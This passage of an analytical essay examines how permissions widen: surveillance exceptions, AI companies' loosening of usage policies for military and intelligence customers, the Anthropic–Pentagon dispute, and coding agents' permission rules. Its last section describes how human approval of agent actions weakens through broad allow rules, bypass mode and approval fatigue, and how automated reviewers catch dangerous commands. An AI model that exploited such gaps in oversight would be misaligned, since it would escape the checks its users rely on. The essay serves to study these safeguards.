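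An experiment can remove this kind of common cause. *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) reports three survey experiments run in Israel in 2016. Respondents read that terrorist attacks by Jewish Israelis had increased, then decided whether to let the Israel Security Agency use physical measures when interrogating Jewish Israeli citizens about terrorism.

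In the first experiment, the researchers randomly gave 1,206 people one of 20 versions of the policy. The versions differed in how long the policy would last, from six months to permanently, and how long it had already been in force, from zero to five years. People were more willing to extend the policy when it was already in force than to approve it as a new one. Everyone had read about the same attacks, so the attacks cannot explain the difference. The researchers did not tell anyone whether the existing policy worked, but some respondents may have assumed that it did because it was the law, which is the inference Volokh describes.

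People in the experiments also approved a temporary measure more readily when the researchers presented it as a compromise. These two findings suggest how a temporary power might become permanent. Doubtful legislators accept it for a year to settle an argument, and when the year ends, the fact that it already exists counts in its favour.

This is the most direct evidence for the causal argument, but it covers only part of that argument. The respondents considered keeping the same policy for longer, not widening it to new people or purposes. They were also members of the public answering a questionnaire about one very contentious subject, without the pressure legislators face from colleagues and lobbyists.

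Some case studies of real laws suggest the same thing. Motsenok and colleagues cite Finn and Ip, who found that legislatures often renewed temporary counterterrorism measures without further deliberation. When a measure did end, it was often because political conditions had changed, not because of the sunset clause.

### Cases chosen because they grew

Anyone who collects examples of function creep will find that permissions grow, because permissions draw attention when they grow. Suppose a country grants 100 exceptions, and ten of them widen over the next decade while the other 90 stay as they are or lapse. Journalists, campaigners and scholars write about the ten. A reader who knows only their work may guess that nearly all exceptions widen, when only one in ten did.

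Eurodac, the Swedish wiretaps and the licence plate cameras can show how permissions widened, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers would have to follow a complete set of powers from the day each began, including those that stayed narrow and those that lawmakers cut back.

Nobody seems to have published such a study of surveillance powers. Bar-Siman-Tov noted in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (2017) that there was little empirical work even on temporary laws in general. In 2003, Volokh asked for studies of cases where a slippery slope looked likely but did not occur.

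The closest substitute is research on referendums. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied 1,640 local votes on funding to preserve open land, held by 1,031 US municipalities between 1988 and 2012. They compared places where a first referendum narrowly passed with places where it narrowly failed. Chance largely decides a very close vote, so the two groups should otherwise be much alike.

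Places that narrowly lost a referendum went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums on average than places that narrowly won, and passed about 0.28 more. This counts against a simple version of political momentum, in which a victory leads to more referendums, though the winners already had their money and so had less reason to ask again. About half of the places that tried again after a defeat succeeded at the second attempt, so a city that turns down a first exception may only be postponing it.

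A similar comparison covers more than 800 state policies that American voters narrowly approved or rejected from 1900 onwards. A century later, just under 80 per cent of the approved policies were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of the rejected ones. The most likely reason the effect lasts so long is that people stop paying attention to the issue after the vote. There is no evidence that they came to like the policies more after living with them, as an attitude-altering slope would require, and only weak evidence that one version of a policy led to a stronger one. Few of these votes probably concerned surveillance, but the results are a reason not to assume that people will come to support a law just because it exists.

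### Whether people can stop later

A common reply to slippery slope arguments is that people who accept one exception can still refuse the next, and Volokh agrees that they often can. Suppose 30 per cent of voters want no street cameras, 40 per cent want cameras without face recognition, and 30 per cent want cameras with it. Suppose too that the first and third groups each prefer the middle option to the opposite extreme. The middle group can vote with the third group to install cameras, and then with the first to keep face recognition out. The policy remains cameras without face recognition unless something else changes, such as people's attitudes or the cost of adding the software.

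The people who decide on a later step may not be the people who accepted the first. Cameras with face recognition are easy to distinguish from cameras without it, but that distinction only prevents the next step if the voters, judges or officials of the day choose to stop there. Sometimes they do. Illinois restricted the use of license plate data after its cameras were already running, and many cities have cancelled their Flock contracts.

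In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen (2017) reject the idea that surveillance spreads automatically. They use actor-network theory, a sociological approach in which a technology spreads only if somebody brings the necessary people, laws and equipment together and keeps them together. Their main example is the Danish police DNA database, which began in 2000 for serious crimes such as homicide, sexual assault and arson.

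The law did not let the police register burglars, but a loophole let them store unidentified DNA from any crime scene. That autumn, police on the island of Bornholm began sending in DNA from the cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles that burglars left behind. Early in 2001, one suspect's DNA matched four of the stored traces, and police eventually charged the suspect with 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts copied the method. By 2004, unidentified profiles from burglaries far outnumbered all other profiles in the database combined. In 2005, parliament let the police register burglars and most other people charged with crimes that carry a prison sentence.

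This case fits the causal argument quite well. The loophole allowed a new practice, which had become normal by the time parliament widened the law. But a new laboratory technique might explain the change in the law instead. The Bornholm police relied on this technique, which could read DNA from traces of saliva, whereas the old one had needed visible amounts of blood or semen. Police forces with the new technique would probably have wanted to use it on burglaries even without the loophole, and they might have persuaded parliament to allow it.

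Bøge and Lauritsen also describe an expansion that stalled. A plan that began with a treaty signed in Prüm, Germany, in 2005 was meant to let police across the European Union search one another's DNA databases by August 2011. Some countries had no database, the national profiles only partly matched, and much of the software was incompatible. Five years after the deadline, the network was only partly working, and Denmark was not fully connected. Expansion can therefore be difficult, but the obstacles in this case were mostly technical problems that engineers can fix.

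Proof that one exception caused the next would not show that the result was bad, because sometimes the people who accepted the first exception also want the second. San Francisco's voters approved Proposition E, and many Danes who supported a DNA database for murder cases may have been pleased to see it catch burglars. One step may still have caused the other, but these people have nothing to regret. By Volokh's definition, a slippery slope exists only for someone who opposes where it leads.

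### How fear of the next step blocks the first

People who expect an exception to grow may reject it even if they think it useful. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. Some gun owners might think a gun register could help solve crimes but still oppose it, because the government could use it to decide which homes to search if it later banned guns. A constitutional right to own a gun would remove much of that fear. A limit on what the government may do later can therefore make a modest regulation easier to pass now.

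Volokh sees the same bargain in the founding of the United States. Many people feared that a small federal government would become a powerful one, and the Constitution's checks and the Bill of Rights helped reassure them. He concedes that the government grew considerably, but thinks the Constitution probably slowed its growth.

A councillor might want licence plate readers for kidnapping investigations but vote no because she fears they will be used for immigration searches. She can more easily vote yes if state law forbids those searches and a court will enforce the ban. But the limit has to be binding. San Francisco's supervisors accepted live monitoring as a fifteen-month trial and later removed the end date, so a sceptic there has little reason to trust another trial.

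Refusing the first step is also risky. Volokh points out that voters who see opponents as obstinate may turn against them and support the measure those opponents feared. He also suggests pairing a gain for one side with a gain for the other, so that neither side looks like the winner and builds momentum.

### Comparisons that would separate cause from coincidence

The most useful evidence would come from similar places that differ in a single exception. Suppose 20 cities pass nearly the same surveillance ordinance, but only ten of them let the police keep using existing technology without a vote. A researcher could follow all 20 for a decade and record every later change, including those that narrowed police powers. A terrorist attack or a new federal policy should affect both groups. If the exception itself matters, the ten cities with it should expand police powers more often than the others,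 and the gap should appear only after they adopt it.

It is hard to tell whether one exception causes the next because cities choose their exceptions. A city with an influential police department may be more likely both to adopt a generous exception and to widen it later. Close referendums reduce this problem, as in the land preservation study, but few cities put surveillance exceptions to a public vote. A one-vote margin on a council of eleven is also much less random than a narrow result among thousands of voters. Shared databases further complicate the comparison, because when a city refuses the exception and its neighbour accepts it, police elsewhere may be able to search the first city's data through the neighbour.

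Records of debates and votes could help distinguish the mechanisms. If a precedent mattered, supporters of the wider permission should have cited it, and undecided legislators should have given it as a reason for their votes. If people overlooked small changes, later steps should have drawn less press coverage and fewer objections than a single large proposal did elsewhere. If momentum mattered, legislators should have switched sides soon after a lobby's defeat while their opinion of the policy stayed the same. Where researchers find none of these signs, and costs did not fall either, a common cause is the better explanation.

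## Exceptions in AI companies' usage policies

An AI company can loosen its usage policy without the public vote that San Francisco's supervisors needed to loosen the city's surveillance ordinance. It can edit a web page, or exempt a single customer in a contract that nobody else can read. Since 2024, several of the largest American developers have opened their models to military and intelligence agencies in one or both of these ways.

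### How a usage policy works

A usage policy sets out what an AI company's customers may do with its models. It applies both to people who chat with a model and to businesses that build one into their products. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, prohibits dozens of uses of its Claude models, including designing weapons and tracking people without their consent. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms.

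An AI company writes, interprets and enforces its own usage policy. At Anthropic, a Safeguards Team looks for violations and may warn customers, limit their access or close their accounts. Automatic filters also block some outputs, but customers with a good reason, such as authorised security research, can apply to have certain filters adjusted. Customers have no vote on policy changes, though they may get notice of them. OpenAI dated its latest revision 21 October 2026, a month before it took effect.

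A contract can override the policy for one customer. Anthropic "may enter into contracts with certain governmental customers" and tailor the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract's limits and safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) similarly allow the company to grant specific partners "case-by-case exceptions".

There is a decent reason for discretionary exceptions in AI companies' usage policies. A rule that stops a stalker from tracking a former partner would also stop an intelligence agency from tracking a foreign arms dealer. But the company that grants an exception also decides whether its conditions are met, and it usually wants the customer's business.

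### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. In its new usage policy, OpenAI dropped the ban on military use and instead prohibited customers from using the service "to harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example. OpenAI did not announce the change, which became widely known two days later through The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

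OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first said the company had wanted broad principles that were easy to remember. He declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. He later added by email that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The second explanation is more informative. The old wording ruled out an army using ChatGPT to process purchase orders, which the new wording did not rule out because the army is not using it to hurt anyone.

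Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasised "flexibility and compliance with the law". In its changelog, OpenAI still describes the January 2024 revision only as making the policies "clearer" and more specific to each service.

OpenAI later added an approval rule to its *Usage policies*. The 2025 version prohibited "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval", and the November 2026 version extended this to law enforcement. This time OpenAI listed the new requirement in the changelog. The rule stops an agency from signing up and starting work without approval, but OpenAI can still approve almost anything.

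OpenAI's move from the ban to its 2026 contract with the Pentagon is a mild case of function creep under the working test. The original limit was clear, and by July 2026 OpenAI was describing its "existing work" with the department. The company was entitled to drop the ban, and anyone could compare the two versions of the policy, but it presented a substantive change as a stylistic improvement. In July 2026 it finally published principles for such work and acknowledged "an evolution in our approach". This comes close to open revision, although the principles do not mention the old ban.

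### Anthropic's exceptions for selected agencies

In June 2024, Anthropic announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that it had written "contractual exceptions" to its usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies". The exceptions allowed "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", such as identifying sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. Every other restriction remained, including those on weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. Anthropic did not name the agencies or publish the contracts.

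Anthropic later described a wider range of government uses. The Washington Times (2025) reported in June that the company had made special Claude Gov models and expected agencies to use them for "operational support and strategic planning" as well as intelligence analysis. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive listed "operational planning, cyber operations, and more" among the military's uses of Claude.

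Some of the new uses may never have needed an exception. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) banned "battlefield management applications" but not every kind of planning, and a ban on malicious cyber operations does not cover defensive ones. But planning a military operation is not foreign intelligence analysis, and Anthropic does not appear to have announced that it had widened its June 2024 exception. It mentioned the new uses in passing, as achievements. This was probably function creep, but only the contracts could show whether and when the company changed the limit.

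Anthropic's rules on weapons became more detailed for ordinary customers. The 2024 policy prohibited them from producing, designing or distributing weapons, and the current one also lists targeting, fire control and arming drones. Anthropic kept these strict public rules while giving some governments different ones, and the public policy does not show how different they are.

In 2024 Anthropic banned "any official local, state or national law enforcement application", except for back-office work and the search for missing persons. The current policy replaces this general ban with a list of prohibited uses, such as recommending whom to arrest or tracking people through previously collected data. Anthropic said in *Usage policy update* (2025) that the rewording did not change what police could do. But a police use that nobody had thought of was forbidden under the 2024 wording and is now allowed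 unless it falls under a listed ban. The practical difference may be small, because the list is long. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* relayed complaints that the policy was hampering law enforcement agencies.

### Meta's exception and Google's withdrawn pledge

Meta lets people download its Llama models and run them on their own computers, but its policy bans using them for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, but it kept the ban for everyone else.

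Meta made this exception openly, announcing it and naming some of the companies that would benefit. The remaining ban is hard to enforce because Meta cannot see what people do with downloaded files. Researchers linked to China's military had already adapted an earlier Llama model for intelligence work. The exception mattered mainly to organisations that follow licence terms, such as Lockheed Martin.

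Google's limit was a pledge about its own work rather than a rule for customers. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, the company promised not to pursue weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In February 2025 Google removed both promises. Its new principles include human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

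Google published the new principles along with an argument that democracies should lead the development of AI, and was more open about the change than OpenAI had been about its edit. But an outsider could have checked the old promise about weapons against a product's description. The new commitment to international law is harder to check, because governments on opposite sides of a war often both claim to respect it.

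### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two then disagreed over the terms for using Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would accept this only with two exceptions, for the mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human.

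Anthropic's public usage policy is a set of prohibitions, and the 2024 exceptions lifted some of them for selected agencies. The Pentagon instead proposed a general permission, so Anthropic had to argue for each exception that would limit what the Pentagon could do.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for objecting to surveillance and to fully autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he argued that the law had "not yet caught up" with AI. Government agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he wrote that fully autonomous systems might one day prove critical to national defence but that current AI was too unreliable to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability,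 but the department had not accepted.

According to Amodei, the department threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to force the company to drop the limits. He called the last two threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. They are easier to reconcile than he suggested, because a military that depends on a product has more reason to fear a supplier who can restrict it.

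The next day, 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was ordering the designation. President Trump also told government agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that the government had never publicly applied this label to an American firm, and said the two exceptions had "not affected a single government mission to date".

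Anthropic meant that the limits had not hindered the Pentagon. If so, they had also not stopped it from doing anything, as far as the company knew. The department could answer that it should not have to discover a supplier's limit during a crisis.

### The rulings in California and Washington

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on separate legal grounds. A federal judge in California struck down one designation on 27 August 2026, as Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. The judge called it "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She found that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on AI.

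On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

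Katsas's argument is more about the supplier's continuing control over the product than about the two written exceptions. A rifle maker cannot alter a rifle after delivery, but an AI company can retrain a model or add a filter. That control would be a worry even if Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's terms. The same worry might apply to OpenAI, which has kept "full discretion" over the safety filters on the models it supplies.

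In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). It argued that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December 2026, one designation of Anthropic had been struck down and the other was still in force.

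Neither case was about whether the Pentagon may insist on "any lawful use" when it buys AI. Amodei had already accepted that the department could choose contractors who shared its vision.

### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

On the day of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had reached its own agreement to supply models for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

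The contract language that OpenAI published is weaker than the red lines. It lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban therefore applies only where another rule already requires human control. The main such rule, Directive 3000.09, requires testing and appropriate human judgment but does not ban autonomous weapons.

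The first version of the surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. It drew heavy criticism, and Altman conceded that the initial agreement had been "opportunistic and sloppy", according to EFF. Within days, OpenAI and the department agreed to add that the department must not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought commercially. The two sides had not yet formally signed the change when Axios reported it in *Scoop* (2026).

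The sentence on commercial data addresses one of Amodei's main examples, so on this point OpenAI obtained something close to what Anthropic had wanted. The dispute is over the words "intentionally" and, in the further sentence, "deliberate". The government may collect an American's email to a foreigner it is watching, and it has long called such collection incidental. On that reading, it could gather a great many Americans' messages without intentionally surveilling any of them. In *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the wording was a "get out of jail free card".

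The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, and another critic it quoted, former army official Brad Carson, co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. But readers can check this criticism against the published clauses, though not against the rest of the contract, which OpenAI has declined to release.

OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as wording. It runs the models in its own cloud with its own filters, and engineers with security clearance work alongside the government. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon itself, which the contract does not allow. That restriction is an obstacle for a drone that loses its radio link, but less of one for a weapon with a good connection, since a model in a data centre could still choose the targets.

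The filters may be the best part of the arrangement, because they do not depend on how the Pentagon reads a clause. OpenAI claimed that other developers had reduced their models' safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. But Altman told his staff that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology, according to a CNBC report that The Intercept cited.

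By July the limit on weapons had changed again. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) sets out the principles that now govern this work. OpenAI will not support systems that attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". But a person need not decide on "every discrete system action", and uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", though OpenAI says it will look at them especially closely.

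In February, OpenAI's red line was that its technology would not be used to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the old restrictions are consistent with the new principles, and they are if a weapon stops being autonomous once a commander has set the type of target, the area and the time limit. Many readers of the February announcement would have taken it to promise more.

OpenAI also expects its decisions on individual projects to "establish precedent" and build up a body of "case law". Unlike courts, which publish their case law, OpenAI has promised to share its precedents only within the company, as far as secrecy allows. One approved project could therefore be used to justify the next without outsiders hearing of either, whereas Sweden's old exception was used to argue for a wider law in a public bill.

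### Why "lawful" is a moving limit

The limits of a contract for "any lawful use" can change after it is signed. Congress can amend statutes, and the Pentagon can amend its own directives without asking Congress. The essay *All Lawful Use* criticizes OpenAI's contract on the grounds that several of the contract's protections depend on department policy, which the Pentagon can change by itself.

OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. It cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version. Elsewhere it mentions "applicable law" and "applicable DoD directives" without dates, and a Pentagon lawyer would probably read these as whatever versions are in force at the time.

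People can also disagree about what a law means when its text hasn't changed. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, wrote that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyse commercially available data at scale. But a declassified intelligence report from 2022 described the government, including the Defense Department, collecting such data. The Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' phone locations without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval. If OpenAI's expert thought a use was illegal and the Pentagon's lawyers thought it was legal, the word "lawful" could not have settled whether the contract allowed it. The added sentence on commercial data did more to settle this because it named the practice.

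Technology can widen what a law permits even if nobody changes or reinterprets the law. Suppose an analyst needs a day to build a profile of one person from purchased data. An agency with a thousand analysts working 250 days a year could profile 250,000 people a year, less than 0.1% of Americans. If a model builds the profiles instead, the purchases are just as legal, but the agency could profile everybody. Swedish law on phone metadata came to permit more in a similar way once phones began to record where people were.

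A lawful-use limit can also become stricter when the law changes. If Congress required a warrant for purchased location data, every contract with that limit would tighten at once, without renegotiation. A vendor's own list of banned uses would not change automatically.

An exception clause that permits "any lawful use" is about as loose as possible. It needs no trigger and lasts as long as the contract. The government's own lawyers are the first to review a use. A court may later disagree, but only if someone learns of the surveillance and can bring a case.

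### Whether governments or vendors should set the limits

The Pentagon has a strong democratic argument. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. If each supplier set its own rules of war, a commander might have to know which company's model each tool used, and a change in a company's management could change what the army can do. Amodei himself wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". EFF, one of the fiercest critics of OpenAI's contract, also thinks companies should not have this much power over people's privacy.

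Vendors' limits have not been very durable either. OpenAI dropped its ban without announcing the change, and Google withdrew a pledge after less than seven years.

On the other side, a company that refuses to sell its product for a certain use has not made a law, because the Pentagon can buy from another company, as it did within a day. Amodei also said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. It wanted a contract term that the department could read in advance and reject. If the law has not caught up with what AI can do, relying on it alone leaves people unprotected until Congress acts, and Congress has known for years that agencies buy location data.

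The democratic argument seems right about who should make the final rule, and it is strong against a supplier who interferes with a model during an operation, but weaker against a limit that both sides agree to in writing. Judges have so far disagreed on whether the government may penalise a company for refusing to agree. Anthropic's argument that the law lags behind is stronger for surveillance than for weapons. The Pentagon can test whether a weapon is reliable and has strong reason to, but it has much less reason to look for gaps in the privacy laws that restrict it. OpenAI says it supports legislation on both subjects, which would take the decision away from suppliers and the Pentagon.

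### What outsiders can check

The six parts of these exceptions show how much depends on unpublished terms.

| Part | Anthropic's government exceptions | OpenAI's approved uses, November 2026 | OpenAI's Pentagon contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate | OpenAI approves a partner's proposed use | Any lawful purpose |
| Who may invoke it | Anthropic, for selected government customers | OpenAI, for specific partners | The Pentagon, though its intelligence agencies need a new agreement |
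| What it allows | Foreign intelligence analysis, as announced in 2024; later terms unpublished | The approved use only | Lawful uses within the contract's stated limits |
| How long it lasts | Not stated | Not stated | Not published |
| What record it leaves | Unpublished contract | Written terms in some cases | Published extracts; full contract withheld |
| Who reviews it | Anthropic, which promised regular evaluations | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff and filters, and government oversight bodies |

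The Pentagon contract was partly an open revision, because OpenAI announced that the military could now use its models for all lawful purposes. Outsiders cannot judge whether the military keeps to the remaining limits. If analysts began to use a model for something close to domestic surveillance, the public would not learn of it from the contract or the usage policy.

Evidence of actual use comes mostly from the companies, which have an interest in sounding useful. Amodei described Claude as "extensively deployed" across national security agencies but gave no figures. When OpenAI dropped its ban in January 2024, The Intercept looked through custom versions of ChatGPT and found signs that military personnel were already using it for paperwork. In 2023, OpenAI had refused to say whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon.

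Researchers discovered the immigration searches of licence plate data because police departments had to release their search logs under public records laws. They cannot get a comparable log of military AI use. OpenAI wants high-risk projects to let government oversight officials see how agencies use its models, with audit logs "where the risk warrants". But it accepts that its own view of that use "may appropriately be limited" in some sensitive settings.

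## How AI agents' permissions widen

AI agents use tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Two widely used agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and test software. A usage policy limits what customers may do with a model, but it does not specify which files the model may open on a particular laptop. The person using the agent usually has to decide that, sometimes dozens of times a day.

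### How an agent gets permission to act

An agent on a developer's laptop normally runs under the developer's own account. If she can delete the company's customer records from that laptop, so can the agent unless something stops it. The permission system therefore works mostly by restricting the access the agent inherits from her.

Codex limits what the agent can do first with a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can by default edit files and run commands inside the project folder, but it must ask before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. Claude Code also offers a sandbox, but it relies heavily on prompts and rules. Anthropic's documentation describes three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets the agent act without asking, an ask rule makes it ask every time, and a deny rule forbids the action. Claude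 Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, so even a more specific allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule.

If no rule matches, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. The user can refuse, approve the command once, or approve it and stop further prompts of that kind. She can also switch to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in her place, or to bypass mode, which skips the prompts. Anthropic advises using bypass mode only on isolated machines where the agent can't do damage. Codex has equivalents of both modes, called Auto-review and full access.

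Chatbots can also act through connected accounts, such as a user's email or calendar. For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, they had to approve every action that a permission policy covered and found no way to approve any in advance. In its agent mode, which operates a remote web browser, they found no way to set a policy. They concluded that commercial agents tend to offer either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that users can hardly inspect or control.

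### From one test command to a whole project

Suppose Claude Code has changed a website's login page and is about to run the project's tests with `npm test`. The permission prompt lets the user approve this run only, or approve it and stop further prompts for `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any text or none.

If the project has 40 test files and the agent can add one file's name to run it alone, the rule covers 41 commands: the bare `npm test` and one for each file. If the agent can name any combination of files, the rule covers more than a trillion commands (2 to the power of 40). All of them run tests, so the increase is less serious than it sounds.

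Claude Code also saves the rule in a settings file for the project and applies it to every later session there, including those unrelated to the login page. If the agent runs tests 40 times a day on 250 working days, one click covers 10,000 runs in a year. Permission to edit files, by contrast, ends with the session, according to Anthropic's documentation.

| Permission | Commands it covers in the example | How long it lasts |
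|---|---|---|
| Yes, once | One run of `npm test` | That run |
| Rule for `npm test` | One command, any number of times | Until the user removes it |
| Rule for `npm test *` | 41, if the agent names at most one file | Until the user removes it |
| Rule for `npm *` | Everything npm can do, including installing and publishing software | Until the user removes it |
| Rule for all shell commands | Everything the user can do from the command line | Until the user removes it |

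The prompt offers only the `npm test *` rule, and the user would have to write the two broader ones herself. She can also put a rule in a settings file that her colleagues receive with the code. Claude Code shows each colleague the rules in that file and applies them if the colleague agrees to trust the folder.

A permission's effects can grow even if its text stays the same. For example, an agent allowed to run `npm test` can run whatever the project currently defines as its tests. If someone later adds a step that resets a shared database, the permission covers that too.

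Codex saves an approved command in the user's rules file rather than the project's, so the permission can apply in other projects too. It may also suggest a rule covering every command that begins with the same words. OpenAI tells users to review these suggestions carefully.

### Rules that allow almost anything

A rule that always lets an agent run tests is usually sensible. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` is much broader, because Python is a general programming language and a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI found "a sizable minority" of its own Codex users had such a rule. They also describe a rule that always let Codex start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals.

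According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The post adds that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent have rules for Python or similar languages, which allow nearly as much. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; otherwise, about half did. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

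Many users have therefore given agents far more access than any single task needs. The figures do not measure whether users regretted this, or how often agents used the access for something users would not have allowed.

### What a 93 per cent approval rate shows

Users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the company put the figure at 97 per cent. The company says people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem it calls approval fatigue.

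A high approval rate does not prove that a reviewer is fatigued. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten of them are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent, only one percentage point less than someone who approved everything. A user who approves 93 per cent has refused 70 requests, which might include all ten dangerous ones or none of them. OpenAI's Auto-review, which does not get tired, approves about 99 per cent of the requests that reach it.

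Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The rejected plans show that users don't accept everything, but people have more reasons to reject a plan than a permission request. They may prefer another design, whereas few people have strong feelings about a command that lists files.

Experienced users let the agent do more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rises to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which draws on Anthropic's research. Users also interrupt Claude more often over the same range, and the rate rises from 5 to about 9 per cent, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy anthropic*.

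These users may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Anthropic describes "a steady accumulation of trust", but it also says that some people may just be changing the settings to suit themselves (text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). Or people who reach 750 sessions may have been keener on agents from the start.

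A survey of 203 developers who use coding agents gives some direct evidence of inattention (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so awareness alone was not enough to make people careful. The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample was not meant to be representative.

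### Tests with planted bad requests

In a better test, researchers plant a known number of requests that users should refuse among ordinary ones, then count how many of the bad requests users catch. They also need to count how many legitimate requests users refuse, because a user who refuses everything would catch every bad one.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind before it made auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. In 110 cases neither the tester nor auto mode stopped the command.

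Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the main explanation, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Perhaps many did not recognise the danger, or did not care what happened to a test environment that held none of their own work. Developers working on their own projects would therefore probably refuse more dangerous commands than the testers did. The post does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

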